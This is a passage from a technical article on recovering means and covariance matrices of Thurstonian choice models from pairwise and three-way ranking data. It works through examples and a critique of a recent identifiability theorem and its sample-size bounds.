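This sum is at least the smaller of the two scores times (s_ij + s_jk), and s_ij + s_jk is larger than s_ik. Dividing by s_ik shows that z_ik is larger than the smaller score, or equal to it if both scores are zero. For the converse, He and Natenzon construct a suitable u, d and F for any set of pair shares that satisfies the condition. Their F need not be the normal curve, so the condition doesn't guarantee that a Thurstonian model fits. But with only three alternatives, one can always find means and spreads that fit if all three shares exceed one half and the condition holds with a strict inequality.

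Moderate transitivity excludes more as the number of alternatives grows. He and Natenzon count the ways of ordering the pair shares by size when no two are equal. Of the orderings that weak transitivity allows, moderate transitivity keeps two thirds with three alternatives, less than a quarter with four and less than one in seventeen with five. Pairwise data can therefore refute every Thurstonian model at once. In one of their examples, a third of the population ranks the alternatives i, j, k, another third j, k, i and the last third k, i, j. Two thirds then choose i over j, two thirds j over k and two thirds k over i, which violates even weak transitivity.

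They also show that pairs give some information about d when strong transitivity fails, because one distance must then be larger than another. One of their examples comes from an experiment by Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan on female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls. The frogs chose call B over A in 63 percent of trials, A over C in 84 percent and B over C in 69 percent. B has the highest value and C the lowest, so the values of B and C differ more than those of A and C. Yet the frogs chose less consistently between B and C than between A and C, which is only possible if the distance between B and C is also larger.

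For a Thurstonian model, the same shares give numerical limits. If the mean of C is set to 0 and the mean of B to 1, the mean of A must lie between about 0.25 and 0.50, because no spread can exceed the sum of the other two. If the shares are exact, the spread between A and C is between 12 and 25 percent of the spread between B and C.

Equal means can narrow the possible spreads further. He and Natenzon also reproduce part of a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo, in which prison inmates in Michigan picked the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it in 85 percent of comparisons with a rectangle of similar shape but only 67 percent of comparisons with one of a different shape. The two equal rectangles split 50 to 50, so in a Thurstonian model their means are equal and both lie the same distance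 below the mean of the larger one. The two scores, 1.04 and 0.44, therefore differ only because the spreads differ, and the spread for the different shapes must be 2.4 times the spread for the similar shapes. Only the spread between the two equal rectangles remains undetermined, and it can be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.4 times the spread for the similar shapes.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues conclude from their theorem that pairwise data cannot account for correlations in this model, which is literally true only when all means are equal. When the means differ, the pairs still never determine the covariance matrix, but they can rule out many candidates, and in the rectangle experiment they fix one ratio between spreads exactly. How many candidates they rule out depends on the choice shares. The shares behind Models A and B satisfy strong transitivity, and in that case the pairs don't even determine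 whether s_12 is larger than s_13.

### What Case V and Case III add

An analyst with only anonymous pairwise comparisons can still get a unique answer by restricting the covariance matrix in advance. The table compares the number of pair scores with the number of unknowns under Thurstone's two main restrictions.

| Alternatives | Pair scores | Unknowns without restriction | Unknowns in Case III | Unknowns in Case V |
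|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 53 | 18 | 9 |

In Case V all the spreads are equal. Setting them to 1 turns each pair score into a mean difference, so pairs identify the means even if some means are equal. An alternative's centred mean is the average of its scores against all n alternatives, counting its score against itself as zero. Vojnović and Yun (2017), in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, study a wider class of models, in which the random parts of the utilities are independent and identically distributed, with any known distribution. Choice probabilities then depend only on the differences between the means, and the only normalisation needed is that the means sum to zero.

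Case V also has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 fewer free parameters than there are scores, so it can be tested by checking whether z_ik equals z_ij + z_jk for any three alternatives. Cattelan's example, a survey of 303 Vienna students, covers the 15 pairs of six universities, and the simple Thurstone model describes them with five parameters. If undecided students count half for each side, the fitted shares are within 3.4 percentage points of the observed ones for all 15 pairs. The largest gap is for St. Gallen against Stockholm, where the fitted share is 63 percent and the observed share is 59 percent. This is a good fit, since the standard error of such a share is nearly 3 points with 303 students. But it is no evidence that the spreads are equal, because by the theorem a family of models with four free parameters and unequal spreads produces exactly the same 15 fitted shares.

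Model A has equal spreads, so it belongs to Case V. If Model B is true, the scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1 pass the only test that three alternatives allow, and the Case V analysis returns Model A. The analyst would then expect about 10 percent of people to pick alternative 3 from the full set, when about 1 percent would.

Vojnović and Yun also ask how much more accurate the estimated means become if people choose from larger sets. For a broad class of their models, which includes the logit model, larger sets reduce the error only marginally. For some other distributions, the error falls much faster. Going from pairs to triplets therefore improves the estimates little in the logit case, and the main reason to use triplets is to learn about the covariances, which these models fix by assuming independence.

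Case III keeps the utilities independent but lets their variances differ. It has n means and n variances, and fixing the zero point and the unit leaves 2n − 2 unknowns. With three alternatives, that is four unknowns but only three scores. Because variances can't be negative, independence narrows the range for the mean of alternative 2 in the family that contains A and B, from 0.25–0.75 to 0.375–0.625. Model B falls outside the narrower range, so it requires correlated utilities under every convention. But independent utilities with means 1, 0.4 and 0 and variances 0.9, 0.54 and 0.1 fit the pairs just as well as Model A does.

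With four alternatives there are six scores for six unknowns, and from five alternatives on there are more scores than unknowns. Thurstone drew the natural conclusion that four specimens are enough. He wrote this about Case IV, his linear approximation to Case III, which has the same unknowns:

S_i − S_j = 0.707 · x_ij · (σ_i + σ_j).

A favourable count is not a proof, however, and here it fails in the situation that Thurstone thought common. Suppose that Case V fits the pair scores exactly, with scale values a_i and all dispersions equal to 1. Then the following values solve every Case IV equation too:

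σ_i = 1 + βa_i

S_i = a_i + βa_i²/2.

Substituting them gives (a_i − a_j) + β(a_i² − a_j²)/2 on both sides. The number β can take any value that keeps all the dispersions positive. If the specimen that serves as origin and unit has a_i = 0, its scale value stays at 0 and its dispersion at 1, so Thurstone's normalisation doesn't remove the ambiguity. Adding specimens doesn't remove it either, because the solution works for any number of them. We therefore can't tell from the pairs whether the dispersions are equal or rise or fall steadily along the scale.

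*A Solution for Case III of the Law of Comparative Judgment* (Burros and Gibson, 1954) presents a method modelled on Thurstone's solution for Case IV, but without the requirement that the dispersions be nearly equal. The steadily rising dispersions above no longer fit the exact Case III equations perfectly, but slightly different ones come very close. Under Case V, four equally spaced specimens could have shares of 69.1 percent for neighbours, 84.1 percent for specimens two steps apart and 93.3 percent for the two ends. Suppose the dispersions are instead 1, 1.5, 1.83 and 2.08, and the means are about 0, 0.90, 2.08 and 3.47, with the gaps set so that neighbours split exactly as before. The last gap between neighbours is now about one and a half times the first, and the last dispersion is about twice the first, but no other share changes by more than 0.05 percentage points. The share for the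 two ends is 93.36 percent instead of 93.32, and its standard error only becomes as small as this difference after about 320,000 judgments of that pair.

Larger differences can occur, as in Thurstone's example with dispersions of 1, 1.5 and 2.25, where the share for the outer pair was 2.1 points from the Case V prediction. How much the analyst can learn about the dispersions from the pairs therefore depends on the pattern of the dispersions, which isn't known beforehand.

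If all the means are equal, every pair splits evenly, and the choices cannot determine the dispersions in Case III, whether there are four alternatives or a hundred with 4,950 pairs. Assuming one constant correlation r in Case I can also leave the model undetermined, despite Thurstone's favourable count of equations and unknowns. If all dispersions are 1, every spread equals √(2 − 2r). Raising r from 0 to 0.5 then multiplies all spreads by 0.707, and multiplying all the means by 0.707 restores every pair score, so r remains undetermined however many specimens the observer compares.

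## Recover the mean and covariance of three alternatives from triplets

Triplets can distinguish Models A and B, although anonymous pairs cannot. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the probabilities of the six orders of any three alternatives determine the means and covariance matrix of their utilities. This holds once the analyst has fixed the zero point and the scale, provided the centred matrix has rank two. The recovery takes five steps, only one of which needs a computer.

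### Which data the theorem needs

Researchers can obtain the six ranking probabilities in two ways. They can ask people for a complete order, for example by asking for the best and the worst of three. Or they can combine anonymous pairs with best-of-three choices, using the identity from the first section:

P(i first, j second, k third) = P(j over k) − P(j best of three).

In Model B, 69.1 percent of people choose 2 over 3 and 30.1 percent choose 2 from all three, so 39.0 percent have the order 1, 2, 3. The other five orders follow in the same way. Conversely, the share of people who choose an alternative from all three is the sum of two ranking probabilities, and the share who choose it from a pair is the sum of three. The ranking probabilities and the choice shares therefore carry the same information, with five independent numbers each. Different people can compare the pairs and choose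 from the triplet, but both groups must come from the same population, and adding a third alternative must not change the utilities of the other two.

Best-of-three choices without pairs are not enough, because for three alternatives they give only two independent numbers for four unknowns. They don't restrict the spreads, since any triangle of spreads can reproduce the three shares with suitable means. In the red bus example with a correlation of 0.9 between the buses, independent utilities with variance 1 would give the same three shares if the car's mean were 0.39 higher than that of the buses. An analyst needs pairs to distinguish these explanations. Half of commuters choose the car over a single bus if the buses are correlated, and 61 percent do if all the utilities are independent.

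With four or five alternatives, the triplets provide at least as many independent shares as unknowns, but a simple example shows that this is not enough to identify the unknowns. Four alternatives form four triplets with two independent shares each, for eight shares in total. There are also eight unknowns: three mean differences and six difference variances, less one for the scale. Five alternatives give 20 shares for 13 unknowns.

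Suppose that all alternatives have independent utilities, and all but one have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The exception has a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of about −0.37. Its larger spread makes it more likely to be chosen from a triplet, and its lower mean makes it less likely. With this mean the two effects cancel, and it is chosen exactly one third of the time in every triplet that contains it. The other two alternatives have the same distribution, so each is also chosen a third of the time. Choices from every triplet therefore split into equal thirds, as they would if all alternatives had the same distribution. Other standard deviations also give equal thirds, each with its own mean, and this remains true when more alternatives are added. In pairs, however, the exception is chosen only 43 percent of the time.

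Cherapanamjeri and colleagues describe best-of-three observations as sufficient, which is correct if pairwise choices are also observed, as their use of the identity requires. Their theorem starts from ranking probabilities, and their guarantees for limited data assume that each person gives a complete ranking.

### Spreads as the sides of a triangle

No spread can exceed the sum of the other two, so three spreads can always serve as the sides of a triangle. Place each alternative at a corner and let the side between i and j have length s_ij. By the law of cosines, the angle θ_i at corner i satisfies

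cos θ_i = (s_ij² + s_ik² − s_jk²) / (2·s_ij·s_ik).

Dividing the numerator by 2 gives the covariance between the differences X_i − X_j and X_i − X_k, by the formula in the section on normalisation. Dividing the denominator by 2 gives s_ij·s_ik, the product of their standard deviations. The cosine of the angle is therefore the correlation ρ_i between the two differences. The people who value i more than j are mostly the same people who value i more than k if the angle is narrow, and tend to be different people if it is wide.

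The size of the triangle depends on the scale of the utilities, which we cannot learn from choices. Its shape contains everything we can learn from choices about the covariance matrix of three alternatives. In Thurstone's Case V, all spreads are equal, so the triangle is equilateral. In his Case III, the utilities are independent, so the covariance between X_i − X_j and X_i − X_k is the variance of X_i. This must be positive, so every angle is smaller than 90 degrees. Conversely, independent utilities can produce any triangle with three such angles. Model B's triangle has an angle of 120 degrees, so the model requires correlated utilities under every convention.

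### The recovery procedure

Write p_i for the best-of-three share of alternative i. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Convert the three pair shares into the pair scores z_12, z_13 and z_23.
2. For each alternative i, find the correlation ρ_i that reproduces p_i, given the two pair scores that involve i.
3. Convert each correlation into an angle, θ_i = arccos ρ_i.
4. Obtain the spreads from the law of sines, s_23 : s_13 : s_12 = sin θ_1 : sin θ_2 : sin θ_3, and set one of them to 1.
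5. Multiply scores by spreads to get the mean differences, μ_i − μ_j = z_ij·s_ij.

Step 2 is where the triplets enter. Alternative i is the favourite if both X_i − X_j and X_i − X_k are above zero. After dividing each difference by its standard deviation, one can write the share as

p_i = Φ₂(z_ij, z_ik; ρ_i).

Here Φ₂(a, b; ρ) is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ lie below a and b, respectively. Standard statistical software computes it. The pairwise choice probabilities determine both scores, so ρ_i is the only unknown.

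A given share p_i corresponds to only one correlation ρ_i because p_i rises strictly with ρ_i. As the correlation rises, the two pair shares stay the same, but the people who prefer i to j and the people who prefer i to k overlap more, so more people prefer i to both. For a normal distribution, the rate of increase equals the joint density of the two standard normal variables at (z_ij, z_ik), and this density is positive everywhere.

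Alternative 1 has the pair of scores 0.5 and 1 in both Models A and B. With these scores, it would be the favourite of 53.3 percent of people if the correlation were −1, 58.2 percent if it were 0, 63.0 percent if it were 0.5 and 69.1 percent if it were 1. Any observed share between 53.3 and 69.1 percent determines the correlation.

The law of sines in step 4 requires a triangle with nonzero area, which the rank-two assumption guarantees. Suppose half of people rank the alternatives 1, 2, 3 and the other half rank them 3, 2, 1. Then every pair splits evenly and the triangle is flat, with an angle of 180 degrees at alternative 2. The utility of 2 always lies between the other two, but we cannot tell from any choices whether it lies halfway or close to one end.

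### Alternatives with equal means

If every pair splits 50 to 50, all the scores are zero and step 2 has an exact solution. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use the standard formula for this case, in which two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ are both positive with probability

1/2 − arccos(ρ)/2π.

Applied to the two differences that involve i, this gives p_i = 1/2 − θ_i/2π, and therefore

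θ_i = π(1 − 2p_i).

The angle is 180·(1 − 2p_i) degrees. With equal means, an alternative is as likely to come last as first, so 1 − 2p_i is the share of people who rank i in the middle. If a tenth of people rank an alternative in the middle, its angle is 18 degrees, roughly that of the car in the red bus example.

The thousand people from the first section split every pair of answers 500 to 500. Suppose that they now choose from all three answers, and that 286 choose the first, 286 the second and 428 the third. The angles are

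θ_1 = θ_2 = 180·(1 − 0.572) = 77.0 degrees

θ_3 = 180·(1 − 0.856) = 25.9 degrees.

The side opposite the third answer is s_12, so s_12/s_13 = sin 25.9°/sin 77.0° = 0.448. Squaring the sides gives the variances of the differences, which are in the ratio 0.2 : 1 : 1. The example in the section on normalisation has the same ratio, and the formulas there give the centred matrix. Of the three possible explanations of the pair counts, the correct one is therefore that two of the answers are similar.

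If each answer had received a third of the choices instead, the triangle would be equilateral. We could not then tell from triplets whether the population was nearly indifferent or strongly disagreed, because the two populations can differ only in the size of the triangle.

A separate result confirms the angle formula. Evans, Rivest and Stark (2018), in *Leading the Field*, derive the chance that each of three independent normal variables with equal means and standard deviations σ_1, σ_2 and σ_3 comes first:

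p_1 = (1/2π)·arccos(−σ_1²/√((σ_1² + σ_2²)(σ_1² + σ_3²))).

The fraction after the minus sign is the cosine of θ_1 when utilities are independent, so this is the same formula in another form. In their model the lowest value wins, but with equal means the probabilities are the same as if the highest value won. The three answers can be described equivalently by independent utilities with variances of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.8. Inserting these variances into the formula gives the correct probabilities of 0.286, 0.286 and 0.428.

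Evans and colleagues wanted to explain why small schools so often have the highest average test scores. Averages over fewer students vary more, but this alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the smaller of two schools with equally able students has the higher average only half the time. They prove that with three or more such schools, the smaller a school is, the more likely it is to have the highest average. For three schools with 50, 200 and 800 students drawn from the same population, their formula gives chances of 42, 32 and 27 percent.

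The triangle shows why this happens with three alternatives. Raising the variance of one independent utility lengthens the two sides that meet at its corner and leaves the opposite side unchanged. The angle at that corner narrows, so the alternative comes first more often. It also comes last more often, and the pairs still split evenly. Best-of-three shares therefore contain information about variances that pairs do not, but an analyst can infer the variances this directly only by knowing that the means are equal. In the earlier example in which all triplets split into thirds, a lower mean offset the effect of the larger variance.

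### Recovering Model B

When the means differ, step 2 requires a numerical search for each correlation. Step 1 gives the same scores for Models A and B, and the table shows steps 2 and 3.

| Alternative | Its two pair scores | Share in A | Correlation in A | Angle in A | Share in B | Correlation in B | Angle in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 63.0% | 0.5 | 60° | 68.7% | 0.929 | 21.8° |
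| 2 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 27.2% | 0.5 | 60° | 30.1% | 0.786 | 38.2° |
| 3 | −1 and −0.5 | 9.7% | 0.5 | 60° | 1.2% | −0.5 | 120° |

The procedure now tells the models apart. Model A gives an equilateral triangle and therefore equal spreads. In Model B, each spread is proportional to the sine of the opposite angle:

s_12 : s_13 : s_23 = sin 120° : sin 38.2° : sin 21.8° = 1.4 : 1 : 0.6.

With s_13 set to 1, the mean differences are 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 between alternatives 1 and 2, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 between 2 and 3, and 1 × 1 = 1 between 1 and 3. Model B started with these means and spreads.

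Cherapanamjeri and colleagues centre the utilities and scale them so that the covariance matrix has trace 3. In this convention, the means become 0.93, −0.22 and −0.71, and the variances become 1.67, 1.10 and 0.23. The covariance is −1.27 between alternatives 1 and 2, −0.40 between 1 and 3, and 0.17 between 2 and 3.

The angles in the table come from unrounded shares. The exact share of alternative 1 in Model B is about 68.65 percent, and rounding it to 68.7 would change the angle from 21.8 to 21.2 degrees. The share is close to its upper limit of 69.1 percent, where small changes in it have a large effect on the correlation. This doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes exact probabilities, but it does affect estimates from real counts.

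### How the original proof works

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a slightly different argument. They first centre the utilities, so that each person corresponds to a point in a plane. For each pair of alternatives, the points where the two utilities are equal form a line, and the three lines divide the plane into six slices. Everyone in the same slice has the same order of preference, and the probability of that order is the share of the population in the slice.

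The population is normally distributed over the plane, usually in an elongated cloud. The proof stretches the plane until the cloud is round, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. This tilts the three lines, so the angles between them depend on the unknown covariance matrix. With equal means, the centre of the cloud lies where the lines cross, so the probability of each order is the angle of its slice divided by 360 degrees. The slice for the order i, j, k has angle θ_j, the triangle's angle at the middle alternative, j.

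Lemma 4.2 corresponds to step 1. It shows that each pair share fixes a pair score, which is the signed distance from the centre of the cloud to one of the lines. Lemma 4.3 corresponds to step 2 and recovers the angle between two lines from these distances and the probability of one region between the lines. Its proof reverses the direction of some comparisons so that both distances are zero or positive. For alternatives 1, 2 and 3 in Model B, one such region contains the people who prefer 2 to 1 and 3 to 2. This is the slice for the order 3, 2, 1, which holds 0.7 percent of the population.

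To prove that the region's probability rises with its angle, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues hold the two distances fixed and increase the angle. The region widens, which always raises its probability. The centre of the cloud, whose position depends on the distances and the angle, moves towards the region or stays in place, which cannot lower the probability. The formula for the rate of increase in step 2 gives the same conclusion without any change of direction.

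The proof of Theorem 4.1 then replaces the law of sines with a pair of linear equations. The difference between alternatives 1 and 3 is the sum of the difference between 1 and 2 and the difference between 2 and 3:

(X_1 − X_2) + (X_2 − X_3) = X_1 − X_3.

In the stretched plane, each of these differences is represented by an arrow whose length is the spread of that difference. Lemma 4.3 gives the directions of the arrows but not their lengths. Setting s_12 to 1 leaves two unknown lengths, and the two coordinates of the plane give two linear equations for them. For Model B, the solutions are s_23 = 0.429 and s_13 = 0.714, in units of s_12. Multiplying by 1.4, the value of s_12, gives s_23 = 0.6 and s_13 = 1. Because the three arrows form the sides of the triangle, solving these equations is equivalent to applying the law of sines.

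### The spare number

The ranking probabilities contain five independent numbers, but the model has only four unknowns. This leaves one restriction that the data must satisfy if a Thurstonian model is to fit. It appears in step 5, where the mean differences have to add up:

z_12·s_12 + z_23·s_23 = z_13·s_13.

In Model B this is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. A quicker check, after step 3, is that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees.

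For populations that don't fit the model, the angles sum to less than 180 degrees. This happens because the three lines that divide the plane, when drawn from inconsistent scores and angles, don't meet in a single point and enclose a small triangle. A person inside it would prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, or the reverse, and would have no favourite, so the three best-of-three shares would sum to less than 100 percent. Real shares sum to exactly 100 percent, so step 2 has to return higher correlations, and therefore narrower angles, to reproduce them.

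Suppose the pair shares are those of Models A and B, but 63 percent choose alternative 1 from the full set, 30 percent choose 2 and 7 percent choose 3. All six ranking probabilities are positive, so a population with these preferences could exist. But the angles are about 60, 39 and 77 degrees, which add up to 176 rather than 180, so no Thurstonian model produces these shares. With the same pair shares and 63 percent for alternative 1, the model would require about 27 percent for alternative 2 and 10 percent for alternative 3, as in Model A. The spare restriction therefore provides a test of the normal distribution.

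When all pairs split evenly, the restriction does not limit the best-of-three shares. The shares add up to 1, so the angles 180·(1 − 2p_i) always add up to 180 degrees, and any three shares below one half fit some Thurstonian model perfectly. The restriction then requires only that if two pairs split evenly, the third does too.

### Were these the first identifiability results?

In both the preprint and the version published at ICLR 2026, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues claim that no identifiability guarantees for the correlated probit existed before theirs, even for unlimited data. This claim is too broad, at least for three alternatives.

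Tsai's equivalence classes for Case V and Case III, described in 2000, are already an identifiability result. Tsai also wrote that pairwise data are well known to allow more than one representation of these two cases. For three alternatives, Case III covers every triangle whose angles are all below 90 degrees. The 2025 theorem goes further by also covering right and obtuse triangles and by recovering the means together with the spreads.

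Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite Bunch's 1991 paper for its methods of removing the free shift and scale. But Bunch's check of a covariance matrix takes the variances of the utility differences as given and doesn't prove that a particular kind of choice data determines them. Travel studies also often record times and costs, which shift the mean utilities from one commuter to the next. This variation provides information that the choice shares of a single population alone don't.

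The central step of the recovery dates from 1900, when Karl Pearson published a method for estimating the correlation between two normal variables from data that show only whether each lies above or below a threshold. Psychometricians call the result a tetrachoric correlation. Complete rankings of three alternatives provide this kind of data because they show how many people prefer i to both of the others, to only one, or to neither. Pearson's method gives the angles, and the rest of the recovery needs only basic trigonometry.

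The preprint cites neither Thurstone nor Tsai, so the claim to priority is not based on a comparison with the psychometric literature. The case for novelty is stronger for the other results. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove a theorem on pairs, extend the recovery from three alternatives to any number, and bound the number of answers it requires.

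## Combine triplets for many alternatives and plan the number of answers

For three alternatives, the recovery gives the shape of a triangle whose sides are the three spreads, but not its size. Ten alternatives form 120 triplets, and each triplet gives a triangle measured in its own unit. In Theorem 4.4, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these triangles fit together in only one way, so the ranking probabilities of all triplets determine μ and Σ for any number of alternatives. An analyst can follow the proof as a procedure for recovering them.

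### Put all triplets on one scale

Triplets that share a pair of alternatives also share a side. For example, the spread s_12 is the same in the triplets (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4), because the utilities of 1 and 2 don't depend on the third alternative.

Suppose alternatives 1, 2 and 3 follow Model B, so their triplet gives s_12 = 1.4, s_13 = 1 and s_23 = 0.6. The triplet 1, 2, 4, analysed separately with s_14 set to 1, gives s_12 = 0.7 and s_24 = 0.9. Doubling every s value and mean difference in this second triplet makes the two values of s_12 agree. On the common scale, s_14 is 2, s_24 is 1.8, and the mean difference between alternatives 1 and 4 is 0.4 instead of 0.2.

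Only s_34 is still missing. The triplet 1, 3, 4 gives s_13 = 0.5, s_14 = 1 and s_34 = 0.8 in its own unit. It shares one pair with each of the other triplets, and matching either pair means doubling these values, so s_34 is 1.6. With real counts, the two pairs would give slightly different factors, and a large difference would be evidence against the model.

For n alternatives, the proof takes the scale of the triplet 1, 2, 3 as given. It links every triplet 1, 2, k to this triplet through the pair 1, 2, which yields s_1k for every k. It then links every triplet 1, j, k through the pair 1, j, which yields s_jk. All the spreads and mean differences are then on one scale.

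The last step is to centre and rescale with the formulas from the section on normalisation. In the example, the centred means are 0.580, −0.193, −0.525 and 0.138, and the centred covariance matrix with trace 4 is:

| | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 | Alternative 3 | Alternative 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative 1 | 1.122 | −0.287 | 0.049 | −0.884 |
| Alternative 2 | −0.287 | 0.695 | 0.226 | −0.634 |
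| Alternative 3 | 0.049 | 0.226 | 0.195 | −0.470 |
| Alternative 4 | −0.884 | −0.634 | −0.470 | 1.988 |

An analyst has to assemble this matrix from the spreads, not directly from the centred matrices of the triplets. People's preferences among alternatives 1, 2 and 3 are the same as before, but the covariance between 1 and 3 has changed from −0.40 in Model B alone to slightly positive here, because centring now subtracts an average that includes alternative 4.

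### Why one shared alternative is not enough

Any two triplets drawn from four alternatives share a pair, so their utility scales can be unlinked only when there are five or more alternatives. For example, the triplets 1, 2, 3 and 3, 4, 5 share only alternative 3. If alternative 3 is the reference, with utility zero for everyone, then doubling everyone's utilities for 4 and 5 changes nobody's order within either triplet. We therefore can't detect the doubling from answers to these two triplets, however many we collect.

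Yet the factor matters for choices between the two groups. Suppose that, relative to alternative 3, the utilities of 1 and 4 are independent and both have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. People then split evenly between 1 and 4. After the doubling, 59 percent prefer 4. Anonymous comparisons of the four remaining pairs would not determine the relative scale, because they add only four pair scores for five unknowns, the relative scale and four spreads.

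In Cattelan's example of two beverage studies, one shared beverage was enough to connect the zero points. A second shared beverage is needed to connect the scales as well, unless the analyst fixes the spreads by assumption, as in Case V.

A collection design must therefore include each pair of alternatives in at least one triplet, because otherwise the pair's spread affects none of the observed probabilities. Shared pairs should also connect all the triplets. If the means differ, the rule that mean differences add up can sometimes link triplets that share no pair, but this rule does not help when the means are equal.

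The simplest design that meets both requirements uses every triplet containing one fixed reference alternative.

| Alternatives | Pairs | All triplets | Triplets with a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 36 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 4,851 |

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use a different design for their estimates. For each alternative i, they arrange the others in a binary tree and use the triplets formed by i and two alternatives adjacent to each other in the tree. This takes at most n(n − 2) triplets, or 9,800 for a hundred alternatives. To compare two distant spreads, the analyst multiplies ratios along a chain of pairs, each sharing a triplet with the next. The bound on the relative error grows in proportion to the length of the chain. This design keeps the chain to at most 4(log₂ n + 1) links, or 30 for a hundred alternatives.

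With a fixed reference, three links are always enough to get from s_jk to s_lm, by going through s_1j and then s_1l. The fixed reference therefore needs fewer triplets and shorter chains, but every estimate depends on it. The reference should not be an alternative that people nearly always choose or nearly always reject.

### The observability condition

When the probabilities are known exactly, a triplet with a very rare order is as useful as any other. To deal with limited data, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues add a condition they call observability, which requires every order of every triplet to have a probability of at least γ, for some γ above zero. The probabilities of the six orders sum to 1, so γ is at most 1/6.

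This condition doesn't further restrict the identifiability result. If the centred covariance matrix has rank n − 1, every order of every triplet has a positive probability, and the smallest of these probabilities can serve as γ. Any positive γ is enough for identifiability, but its size matters for estimation because some parameters depend on how often people give the rare orders. In Model B, the rarest order is 3, 1, 2, with a probability of about 0.005.

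An alternative that almost always loses makes γ small. Suppose only one person in a thousand prefers alternative 3 to alternative 1, so the pair score is 3.09. In a sample of a thousand people, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody prefers alternative 3, which makes the estimated score infinite. If three people prefer it, the estimate is 2.75. The spread of alternative 3 is even harder to estimate, because almost nobody chooses it whether its mean is far below the others and its spread is large, or its mean is closer to them and its spread is small. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the few people who prefer alternative 3 to 1 also prefer it to 2.

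Two nearly identical alternatives cause a different problem. If three alternatives have equal means and variances, with a correlation of 0.99 between 1 and 2 and none between either of them and 3, then alternative 3 comes between the other two for only 3.2 percent of people, and γ is 0.016. With a thousand complete rankings, the standard error of this percentage is about 0.56 points, so the ratio of s_12 to s_13 has a relative standard error of about 17 percent. This error is small in absolute terms because s_12 is small, but it matters if the analyst uses the pair 1, 2 to link this triplet to another one. If the other triplet measures s_12 equally badly, every spread that crosses the link has a relative standard error of about 25 percent, so it is better to link triplets through a pair with a large spread.

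Observability implies that every angle of every triangle is at least 360γ degrees, so no triangle can be too flat. It also bounds the variances, because an alternative with a huge variance would rarely fall between two others. For a matrix with trace n, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that each variance is at most 100·log(8/γ)/γ².

A model can be identifiable and still be nearly impossible to estimate. *A Note on Identification in the Multinomial Probit Model* (Keane, 1992) calls identification "extremely tenuous" without exclusion restrictions, although the formal conditions don't require them. An exclusion restriction uses an attribute that affects the utility of only one alternative, such as the fare for a bus. *Multinomial Probit and Multinomial Logit*, which compares the two models for research on voting, finds that weak identification is common and difficult to diagnose in small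 samples of votes among a few parties or candidates, and that it can lead to plausible but arbitrary conclusions. Complete rankings of every triplet contain more information than votes, which reveal only each person's favourite, but estimates from rankings can have the same problem when γ is very small.

### A number of answers that always suffices

Theorem 5.2 gives a number of answers that guarantees a chosen accuracy. Let ε be the largest acceptable error in any entry of μ or Σ, in the centred form with trace n, and let δ be the acceptable risk of exceeding it. The analyst chooses the triplets, and each answer is a complete ranking of three. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the following number of answers is enough, where C is a constant that they don't specify:

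N ≥ C · n² · ε⁻² · γ⁻²⁴ · log(n/δ) · log⁶(n/(γε)).

Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the computing time grows no faster than a power of the size of the problem. It has four steps:

1. Collect rankings for the triplets in the tree design.
2. Estimate the shape of each triangle and the mean differences, as in the recovery for three alternatives.
3. Find the centred matrix with trace n whose ratios of difference variances come closest to the ratios from the triplets, judged by the largest relative discrepancy.
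4. Use this matrix to put the mean differences from all triplets on one scale, and find the centred means that fit them best.

Step 3 replaces the exact linking used in the identifiability proof. With real counts, different chains lead to slightly different scales, so the algorithm searches for a compromise among them. The published description doesn't require the result to be a valid covariance matrix. An analyst would have to add this requirement, which doesn't weaken the guarantee because the true matrix satisfies it.

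The power of γ is large because the proof multiplies worst-case factors. An error of size e in an observed share can cause an error on the order of e/γ⁴ in a correlation between two utility differences, and e/γ¹⁰ in the triplet's covariance matrix. Halving an error takes four times as many answers, so the factor of 1/γ¹⁰ in the error becomes 1/γ²⁰ in the number of answers per triplet. Combining the triplets contributes another factor of 1/γ⁴.

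This makes the bound too large to use as a practical sample size. Even in the best case, with γ = 1/6, the factor γ⁻²⁴ is about 4.7 × 10¹⁸. For ten alternatives and ε = 0.05, the formula gives at least 1.9 × 10²³ answers, before including the constant and the logarithmic factors. With the γ of Model B, γ⁻²⁴ alone exceeds 10⁵⁵. The theorem does establish that, for a fixed γ, the required number of answers grows roughly with the square of the number of alternatives and the inverse square of the error.

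### A number below which estimation fails

Theorem 5.3 shows that these two growth rates are unavoidable. It concerns any method that fixes in advance how many answers to collect for each triplet. If some pair i, j appears in no more than

ε⁻² · log(1/δ) / 4

answers, there is a population for which the method gets some entry of Σ wrong by at least ε/4 with probability δ or more. Both ε and δ must be below 1/16.

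The proof compares two populations with equal means. In one, all utilities are independent with the same variance. The other differs only in having a correlation of ε between i and j. A triplet that doesn't contain both i and j has the same ranking probabilities in both populations, so answers to it cannot distinguish them. Each answer to a triplet that contains both provides information of order ε², so distinguishing the populations takes on the order of 1/ε² such answers. The theorem states that the two normalised matrices differ by at least ε in some entry, but the proof establishes only ε/2, which is still enough for the conclusion about an error of ε/4.

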